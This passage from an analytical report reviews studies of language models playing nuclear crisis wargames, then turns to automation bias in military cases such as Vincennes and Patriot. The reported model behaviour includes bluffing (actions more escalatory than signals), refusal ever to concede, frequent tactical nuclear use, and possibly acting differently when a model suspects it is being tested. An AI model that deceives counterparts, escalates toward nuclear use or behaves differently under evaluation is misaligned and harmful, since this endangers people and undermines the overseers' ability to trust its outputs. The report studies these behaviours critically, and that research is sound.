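Payne measured bluffing by recording signals separately from actions. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At middle levels, its action was more escalatory than its signal 70% of the time. Its opponents had seen this pattern in earlier turns but failed to adapt.

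The game also had random accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with something one to three rungs higher. The player learned this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the resulting action. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games, and some players tried to exploit their accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

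#### Deadlines

Nine games had no stated deadline, and 12 did. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It typically went no further than nuclear posturing in open-ended games, but went beyond threatening an all-out nuclear strike when there was a deadline. In one game about a regime's survival, it acted with restraint for 18 turns, sometimes after threatening much more. On turn 19, just before time ran out, it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on military targets, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

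The deadline may not have caused all of this. Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the story changed along with the deadline. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolates the deadline's effect better with a much simpler game. Two models repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ends the game. Attacking a passive opponent is the best outcome, and being attacked while passive is the worst. Every game stopped after at most ten rounds, but players knew this in only some games. War broke out in 65% of games when the players didn't know about the limit and in all 80 games when they did.

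Game theory predicts this. In the tenth and last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so each player should attack. If both players expect that, they have no cooperation to protect in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The models may have learned this textbook argument and applied it. Human players in similar laboratory games often cooperate until close to the end, so a model can follow the theory more closely than people do.

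#### No model ever gave way

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, and 76% of the games included a threat of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it. In the main text, Payne attributes the other two cases to accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 beyond its chosen action, but some footnotes describe them as GPT-5.2's choice.

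Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of actions. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence.

Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they may have considered any concession ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Because conceding lost territory and settling brought no reward, a player that understood the scoring had good reason never to concede. Replaying the games with a reward for a settlement that both sides accept would be one way to separate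 these explanations.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In a game with many turns, it is hard to tell which detail caused which move. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked single questions so they could change one thing at a time. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that builds planning software for the US military. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about building, preventing or limiting nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and put every version to each of eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

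In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose from five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. Models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers. The lowest and highest rates came from two Chinese models, ERNIE 4.5 and GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of any model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

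Only 43% of escalation prompts got the same answer in all five runs. Even a fairly consistent model can produce a figure this low, since one that chose the same option 85% of the time would give five identical answers only about 44% of the time. It is more worrying that, for 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be so different.

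Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, with full agreement on 72% of prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often. Across the eight models, the share of nuclear options also varied with the state they advised, from 31% for North Korea to 10% for the United States. This may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. When Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of the models' reasoning, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

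The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether 8% or 23% is high. Its fixed options also omit much of what a government would do, such as consulting allies or sending a private message. In a smaller test, the researchers added "None of the above" as an option, and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Most of the alternatives the models gave combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states the company's view that AI should not make nuclear decisions. The results are more relevant to a tool that drafts options for people, because a nuclear threat that regularly appears on the list may start to look normal.

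### Why the results differ so much

Payne (2025) reached almost the opposite result in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, six months before his nuclear games. Five models advised on crises at sea, on a border and over a trade route, where they could negotiate, match the other side's move or escalate. They chose to escalate in only 13 of 965 decisions. One of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4, used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in the later experiment. The same model took part in both experiments, so its training alone can't explain the difference.

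The two experiments had very different rules. In 2025 the bolder options offered more but were less likely to work, so all three options had the same expected value and escalation had no advantage on average. In 2026 escalation won territory. The 2025 figure is also a share of decisions, while the 2026 figure is a share of whole games. Payne's nuclear games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96% of games would include one. A headline figure of "95% of games" is therefore compatible with players doing something else on most turns.

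The players' goals can matter as much as the rules of the game. League and Dawson ran a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. The two sides found ways to avoid war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, it escalated to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so this result is a lead for further research rather than a finding. They contrast their explanation with that of the security scholars Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who attribute escalation to training text full of coercion and deterrence. Both explanations could be right if models learn escalatory ideas from training and their goals determine whether they use them.

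Letting the players talk also made war less likely. War broke out in 65% of Chupilkin's two-player games without messages, but in 42.5% when the players could exchange public messages, although nothing forced them to keep their promises. With three players and no messages, war broke out in 81% of games.

#### Wording and language

In Payne's 2025 study, models facing the border dispute matched the other side's move 75% of the time when the text described a possible loss and 32% of the time when it described a possible gain, although the odds were the same in both versions. Models escalated 12 times in the French translation of the dispute and never in the English version.

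Touchent found even larger effects of language. In the scenario, a model advises Alpha, a nuclear-armed country, against Beta, which cannot retaliate. Launching a nuclear weapon guarantees victory, and the prompt doesn't mention morality or civilians. In the version below, Alpha is already winning, so it doesn't need to launch. The figures are the share of 30 runs in which the model launched anyway.

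| Model | English | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 100% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 97% |

When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. In the version where Alpha is winning, an instruction to reason in Japanese cut Claude's launch rate from 93% to 37%, even though the question was still in English. Surprisingly, Touchent's apparently harmless instruction to write out all reasoning in English had earlier raised that rate from 40% to 93%.

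Nobody has shown that reasoning in a language makes a model more like the leaders who speak it, and the French results for Claude and Gemini went in opposite directions. The border team therefore can't assume that a model playing Northland will be more realistic if it reasons in Northland's language, even though Northland's leader does. If changing the language changes the result, the team has learned that the result is fragile.

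#### Differences between models

The choice of model matters even when everything else stays the same. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) compared three models that chose targets in 90 simulated crises. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.9. The models also became more tolerant of harm as the crises went on. The average number of civilian casualties the simulation assigned to their strikes rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A test with a single question would not have shown this increase.

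The newest models to play in any of these studies include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 as a player. Payne's label for Claude Sonnet 4, "calculating hawk", may therefore be no guide to the model the border team uses. The lesson about wording and rules seems more durable, since it appears in experiments with several generations of models.

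### Making a model less escalatory

Simple instructions can make a model escalate less. Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat a version of the 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues. They ran each variant ten times and gave each country an average escalation score, with more points for more violent actions.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
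| None | 6.37 | – |
| Reflect on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make the output much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The third row concerns temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Each instruction to reflect added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. With the de-escalation instruction, the model stopped using nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

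That claim goes further than an experiment with one small model can support. Payne's players also had to reflect before every move, including on the risk of miscalculation, but still escalated. A reminder to consider de-escalation may have little effect when the rules penalize de-escalation.

A lower score also isn't always better. The instruction is a sensible precaution when a model advises the ally's own leader, but when the model plays Northland, the instruction makes Northland gentler than it may really be. The team could then wrongly conclude that holding back is safe. Low temperature has a similar drawback because it makes the games more alike, and the team is playing them to find reactions it hasn't thought of.

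### From "the model did this" to "Northland would do this"

Suppose the team puts the chance that Northland will attack at 40%, and a model playing Northland then attacks in 60% of runs. Raising the estimate to 60% assumes that another set of runs would give a similar result, that a different wording would not change the result, that the model plays as people do, and that people in a game act like leaders in a real crisis.

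Repetition is the easiest of these to check. The team can run the game 100 times and see whether the figure stays near 60%. Payne's 21 games can't provide this check, because they covered many pairings and scenarios with little repetition. But a stable figure would show only that the team had measured the game accurately. Running the game 100 times in another language, or with a deadline in the briefing, might give 20% or 95%, and no neutral wording would settle which is right.

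Comparisons with human players are not encouraging. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options as students in four American simulations. These covered tensions over Taiwan, the Arctic and the Middle East, as well as a wildfire. In the first round, the models matched the students' choices 25–54% of the time. In the second, after events had moved on, this fell to 16–33%. That was hardly better than chance, since each choice had three to six options and random picks would have matched the students about 17–33% of the time.

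Each group of students also made each decision only once. Another group might have chosen differently, so some of the disagreement probably comes from variation among the students. But the models' explanations showed a more general pattern of emphasising stability and cooperation and rarely reasoning like an adversary, which is a handicap when a model has to play one.

An AI model that plays a wargame well may not play it as a person would. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors, the leading models could play at a deeper strategic level than people. If Northland's leader is tired, proud or badly informed, a model that plays brilliantly may be a poor substitute for that leader. Cohen (2026) thinks, in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, that even a model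 that copied human decision-making would not capture how odd real people are. The team is dealing with one leader, and a model of average human behaviour might miss that leader's most important oddity.

Payne based the two states in his AI wargames loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union between about 1958 and 1962. In 21 games, no AI leader made a concession, and at least one used a nuclear weapon in almost every game. The real leaders both made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

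The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models because, as Payne points out, luck may partly explain the restraint since 1945. But if a simulation gets the best-documented nuclear crisis so wrong, the team shouldn't rely on it for a border dispute that is much less well documented.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that this may be unavoidable with high-stakes tasks, because developers rarely let models handle them for real and a model could reasonably guess that it is in a test. A nuclear crisis between Alpha and Beta is an obvious example. Touchent had to present his scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. Their willingness to launch in the game is therefore weak evidence of what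 they would recommend to a real government. Human players also know they are in a game, and League and Dawson note that games push them towards action in a way that reality doesn't.

The 60% would be evidence about Northland only if models attacked more often when playing states that really were about to attack than when playing states that weren't. None of these experiments tested that. Until one does, the team should give the result a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave its estimate at 40%.

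### A sound use in the border example

Matlin argues that no wargame using language models should inform a crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument, open to inspection, that the system is safe for that use. Until there is one, the proper use of such games is to test AI advisers themselves. Requiring a safety case is reasonable for a game that produces odds or ranks the leader's options. Matlin lists "decision laundering" among the dangers, and a leader who already wants to send bombers could easily find a run in which bombers worked. The requirement seems too strict for a game that only suggests possibilities, if people judge each possibility on other evidence.

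Suppose the ally is considering the compromise of sending anti-tank missiles and privately promising to remove them when the brigades leave. The team first lists how it thinks Northland might react, so that the models don't narrow its thinking. It then asks three different models to play Northland, giving each one the team's three hypotheses in turn as Northland's motive. With 20 runs for each combination, that makes 180 runs.

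The team mentions a deadline in only some of the runs, varies the wording and the language, and leaves the temperature high. It lets the models describe their moves freely, tells them that offers and concessions are allowed, and awards no points for territory. Each run stops after Northland's first reaction, so the team doesn't need an umpire.

Running a wargame many times helps bring out rare ideas. If a reaction appears in 2% of runs, the team has an 18% chance of seeing it at least once in ten runs and a 97% chance in 180. But more runs won't reveal a reaction that none of the models would ever generate, which is another reason for the team to make its own list.

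Software groups the 180 answers into perhaps 25 distinct reactions. The team ignores how often each reaction came up, because those counts reflect the prompts and the models. For each reaction, people who know Northland ask whether its forces could carry it out, what motive it would serve, and what the first visible sign would be. They cross off a naval blockade because Northland has too few ships.

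One reaction that the team hadn't listed appears in only three runs. Northland announces that the exercise is over and sends its soldiers home by train, but leaves their vehicles in the strip. An analyst remembers that Russia left equipment behind when it withdrew troops from near Ukraine in the spring of 2021. With the vehicles in place, the brigades could return within days. The ally would be under pressure to remove its missiles, because it had promised to remove them once the brigades left. The team asks the collectors to watch for trains that carry soldiers but no vehicles. It also advises the leader to make the offer conditional on the vehicles going home.

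## When people trust a machine too much or too little

Suppose the border team's detector labels a row of vehicles as bridging equipment, but the imagery analyst thinks they are ordinary trucks. The team has to decide which to believe. Calibrated reliance means following advice as far as is warranted, given how reliable both the tool and the person are.

If the tool is right about 90 images in 100, the analyst is right about 80, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 26 images. The tool will be right in 18 of those disagreements and the analyst in eight. A team with no time to check should go with the tool, but the tool's chance of being right in a disagreement is 69%, well below its usual 90%. In snow, the tool's accuracy might fall to 60%. If the analyst's accuracy stays at 80%, the analyst will be right in 32 of 44 disagreements, and the team should overrule the tool.

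People can go wrong in two ways:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

The table covers errors of action. Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine didn't alert them to it. For instance, some staff reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to flag the outdated intelligence behind the Minab strike, but it didn't.

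Judging people by results, as the table does, can also be unfair. Someone who follows a tool that is right 99% of the time may just be unlucky when it is wrong. Following it is automation bias only if the available evidence showed that the tool was wrong. Likewise, rejecting good advice is algorithm aversion only if the person had reason to rely on it.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and controlled its missiles. Writers use the case as an example of both too little trust in a machine and too much. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Stanley Center, an American policy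 organisation, says that Aegis wrongly identified it as a military jet and the crew trusted the system too much.

The official inquiry supports neither account. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The system's tapes show a steady climb and a single transponder code of a kind that both civilian and military aircraft use. This data fitted an airliner but did not rule out a fighter.

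The fighter label came from the crew. A separate indicator briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Its operator had left it pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off, so it had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague typed that label onto the large screen. Anyone who looked up after that saw "F-14" on one of the most advanced displays in the world.

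The large screens could not show live altitude, but smaller consoles showed the aircraft climbing while a crew member called out that it was descending. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the console in front of him. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

The reason for the false report of a descent is still uncertain. The inquiry suggested that stress had led the crew member to fit the data to what he expected, or that he had confused range with altitude. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, blames a change of track number. The captain asked about track 4474, but the computer had renumbered the airliner and given 4474 to an American jet descending far away, so the answer he got described the jet. *The Vincennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, treats this as a possibility.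 The inquiry's timeline gives it some support, since crew members remembered a speed of about 445 knots, which is close to the jet's 448 and well above the airliner's 380 or so.

The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision, during a gun battle with Iranian boats. The inquiry judged that he had acted prudently given what he was told. It also concluded that he might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source. One senior officer who reviewed the inquiry thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, but another doubted that it settled the issue.

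A clearer case of overtrust happened on another ship, the frigate *Sides*. Cox writes that its captain judged the aircraft to be an airliner but didn't say so, because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture. He couldn't see Aegis's output himself. The inquiry records only that he thought the aircraft was no threat, though some of his crew had recognised it as a regular passenger flight.

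### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft also failed to answer an electronic identification check, probably because of a power fault its crew didn't know about.

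The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system, without focusing on false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider air picture that might have shown them the computer was wrong.

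The crew followed wrong advice, but they had no access to most of the evidence against it. Much of the excessive trust came from the Army's training and rules. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Patriot with Aegis and argues that an organisation can build automation bias into its doctrine and training before any operator uses the system.

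After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each launch, so units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, describes how this failed. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. He had the power to prevent the launch, but he didn't realise that in automatic mode his order would make the system fire. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18.

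Patriot's successes may have made the system harder to distrust. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas it defended, with eight clear successes and one probable success. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. If only one sortie in 10,000 had looked like a missile, Patriot would have had about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. According to the US Army Research Laboratory, two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, involved friendly aircraft.

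### Stanislav Petrov and the overrides people remember

Petrov's response to a false alarm in September 1983 is the favourite example of a person rightly overruling a machine. Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more, apparently after mistaking sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. No official inquiry is public, so the story depends largely on interviews with Petrov and the memoirs of General Yuri Votintsev, a senior commander who revealed it in the 1990s.

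Petrov said that he distrusted the system because it was new and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He later called his decision a 50–50 guess, but he had stronger reasons than that to think the alarm was false. If, for example, the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 100,000 and the new system raised a false alarm one night in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real attack. The system also showed only a few missiles, which made a real attack even less likely.

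Petrov's story still doesn't show that officers should follow their instincts over the computer. People retell it because it ended well. The officer advising the *Vincennes*'s captain also trusted people over the machine's data, but few writers present him as a model.

An agency that remembers only its successful overrides will encourage too many of them. Suppose analysts overrule a tool 40 times in a year and are right ten times. Those ten cases are memorable, but the analysts would have made 20 fewer mistakes by never overruling the tool. The agency has to record how often the tool was right and wrong, both when analysts followed it and when they overruled it, including the cases in which somebody followed good advice and nothing happened.

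### An experiment with West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran one of the few experiments on automation bias in a military group. They invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 236 completed the experiment in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

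Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by looking at its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. The last five were harder, and in some of them one of the three features was completely hidden. In most rounds, participants received a recommendation after their first answer and could then keep or change that answer. In the others, they got no recommendation and their first answer was final.

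The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
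| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets changed their answers much less often than the public. They paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did, and neither group cared much whether the adviser was an AI. The article's text gives overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, but its summary statistics give 14% and 23%. Cadets switched about 60% as often as the public on either set of figures.

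The last two rows of the table are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores. They estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. This is the study's best evidence that the cadets were less prone to automation bias.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to believe. About half the advice was right, so an aversion rate of 44% of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly 90% of the good advice they received. The likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switched to it, so someone whose first answer was already right, and who kept it, seems to count as averse. They concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's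 own answer. Their claim that aversion was far more common than bias needs a new count, limited to cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

Treating low switching as good calibration has another problem. The advice was right half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than a coin toss. Cadets who got 77% right on their own would have done well to ignore it, but they had no way of knowing that. The experiment can't show whether they would have accepted reliable advice. Even the "well-tested" label couldn't help them judge whether the advice was right, since the researchers varied the two separately.

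The comparison has other limits. The surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task hadn't changed and most people still know little about AI, but a public sample from 2025 might have behaved differently. The public also scored 52% in practice, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have more reason to accept help. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they can't say whether West Point's training caused it.

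The cadets were students of about 22, not serving officers under pressure from a superior. They also had a guide to the right answer, at least in the easier rounds, whereas nobody can show the border team what an intention to attack looks like. The experiment did not test errors of omission, because it never let people act when the adviser was silent.

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), an earlier study of 9,000 adults. In that study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If this is right, a short introductory course could make an analyst more prone to automation bias. The levelling off is uncertain, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the knowledge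 questions correctly.

### Does a person with a tool do better than either alone?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Combinations tended to fall short of that benchmark when the task was to make a decision, and to do better when it was to create content. They also tended to beat the benchmark when the person was better than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better.

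In the bridging example, the tool alone gets 90 images right. Tool and analyst are both right on 72 and disagree on 26, so a team that always picked the right side would score 98, while one that tossed a coin in each disagreement would average 85. To beat the tool, the team has to pick the right side in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, and for that it needs some sign of which kind of image the tool tends to get wrong.

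The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and later work gives mixed results. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, little better than the 74% for those with ordinary reference sources, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%.

Forecasting looks more promising. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested two language model assistants with 991 people. Those who used the assistants made forecasts 24–28% more accurate than those of a control group with a weaker model. One assistant was designed to give overconfident advice, but it also improved forecasts. That should worry the border team a little, because it suggests that better average accuracy doesn't prove the users could tell good advice from bad.

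None of this shows whether a person, a tool or both together would best judge Northland's intentions. In the German experiment, a tool helped student soldiers answer factual questions, but the experiment didn't test the tool alone. The agency could properly compare all three options on vehicle counts, but it has too few cases with known answers to do the same for intentions.

### Which remedies work

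Some experimental evidence supports writing down one's own view before seeing the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. As a group, these methods reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, although people disliked the designs that helped most. The cadets also answered first, which may be partly why they switched so rarely. The drawback is that people can become attached to what they have written, much as the *Vincennes*'s crew stuck to their early view.

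Showing a tool's reasons can lead people to trust it too much. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Showing sources is more useful, provided the analyst opens them.

A track record should help people decide when to rely on a tool, and the cadets' response to the testing label suggests that some would use one. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that showing an AI's confidence in each prediction helped people calibrate their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate, partly because people need information the AI lacks in order to correct it. The track record also has to come from conditions like those the team faces.

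A second check helps only if it is independent. Suppose a tool makes ten mistakes, and each of two reviewers would catch 70% of them. The first reviewer misses three. A second reviewer who starts afresh would leave about one of those, but one who approves whatever the first approved would leave all three. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2001) tested professional pilots in a flight simulator and found that crews of two were no less prone to automation bias than pilots flying alone. Patriot's second look didn't use a second sensor either. The border team would do better to give its second reviewer the original images without the detector's boxes, or to wait for another satellite.

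Training with planted errors makes people check a machine's output more. In an experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008), engineering students learned to run a simulated life-support system with an automated fault finder. Those who had seen it fail in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not completely. Just telling people that the system may fail had less effect. After 2003 the US Army added incidents like the two shootings to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks these changes were right but the training is still too short.

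Ellison's *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) recommends that analysts learn what questions a tool can answer, whether its data resembles the case at hand, and what its output represents. It also warns that people examine an output less carefully when it matches what they expected. The advice is sensible, but the essay doesn't test whether such lessons change anyone's decisions. CSET's *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* recommends examinations and regular recertification for operators, which is also sensible, but it doesn't test whether these measures change decisions either.

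Practice without the tool is meant to stop people losing the skills they need to check it. Patriot officers, for example, had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The best-known recent evidence comes from a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of Polish doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop. The study suggests that skills can fade within months, but it didn't test whether regular practice prevents this. The border team's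 agency could run a monthly exercise with the tools switched off and compare the scores over time, which would at least reveal any decline.

Most of these remedies address excessive trust, and some could make people too suspicious. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. In a later study, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. An instructor who plants errors should therefore also show trainees how often the tool was right when they overruled it.

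### What a signature adds

Armed forces often respond to worries about automation by requiring a person to approve the output. Hawley recalls developers claiming that little more than "a warm body" at the console satisfied the requirement for "positive human control". In his experience, a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules. The general who asked for help after the 2003 shootings described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

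Suppose a tool gives the border team's leader 100 statements to approve within an hour, and ten of them are wrong. Checking one properly takes ten minutes, so she can check six. If she chooses them at random and catches 90% of the errors in what she checks, she will remove about half an error on average. The other nine or so will go forward with her signature. People further down the line may trust them more than if nobody had signed, because they will assume somebody checked them.

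A better interface won't fix this if the leader still has only an hour. She needs fewer statements to approve, and someone has to pick out the ones that could change her decision. She also needs information from outside the tool and the freedom to say no without missing the deadline, whatever the law requires of her as a reviewer. In the border team's case, she could get three statements, with ten minutes for each, and the one about the blood supplies could be marked as depending on a single source.

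## Where support ends and the human decision begins

Software may already have influenced an order before the border team's leader signs it. It might have picked which 30 of 300 reports her staff read, or drafted the options on her screen. Signing makes her accountable for the order, but how far she controlled it depends on what the tool did and the conditions in which she signed.

### Seven levels of influence

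Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, sort decision-support systems much as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang do, by whether they describe, predict or recommend. A border team needs a finer scale:

| Level | What the tool does in the border example | What the leader might not notice |
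|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Finds reports about Northland's medical units | A relevant report that the search missed |
| Flag | Marks some vehicles as possible bridging equipment | Bridging equipment with no mark |
| Rank | Puts the blood report 3rd or 300th in the queue | An important report too far down for anyone to open |
| Estimate | Gives a 40% chance of attack | The base rate and evidence behind the figure |
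| Propose options | Lists bombers, anti-tank missiles and a private message | An option missing from the list |
| Recommend | Puts forward the anti-tank missiles | How bad the tool assumes each mistake would be |
| Act | Raises the alert level itself | That there was a choice to make |

Tools further down the table leave less for people to do, but a mistake by a tool near the top can still reverse a decision. The blood report raised the estimated chance of attack from 10% to 40%. A minister who wants to act above 20% would call for action if the search found the report and wait if the search missed it, even though the tool gave her no advice to accept or reject.

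Recommending an action, unlike estimating a probability, requires a value judgement. Under the alert rule, recommending a call-up of reserves at a 40% chance of attack implies that a missed attack is more than one and a half times as bad as a needless call-up. The leader can't see this assumption in the recommendation, and she may disagree with it. A better output would leave the judgement to her by stating the condition: "Call up the reserves if you think missing an attack would be more than one and a half times as bad as calling them up needlessly."

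Blanchard and Bruun point out that when an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, it can attack with no human input, whereas a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on its mistake. They add that the difference can be small in practice. If a crew approves every target on a screen within seconds, human approval prevents very few mistakes. Decision-support systems also influence more stages of an operation than autonomous weapons do, because commanders use them to set priorities and build target lists long before anyone fires.

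### Decision authority and real control

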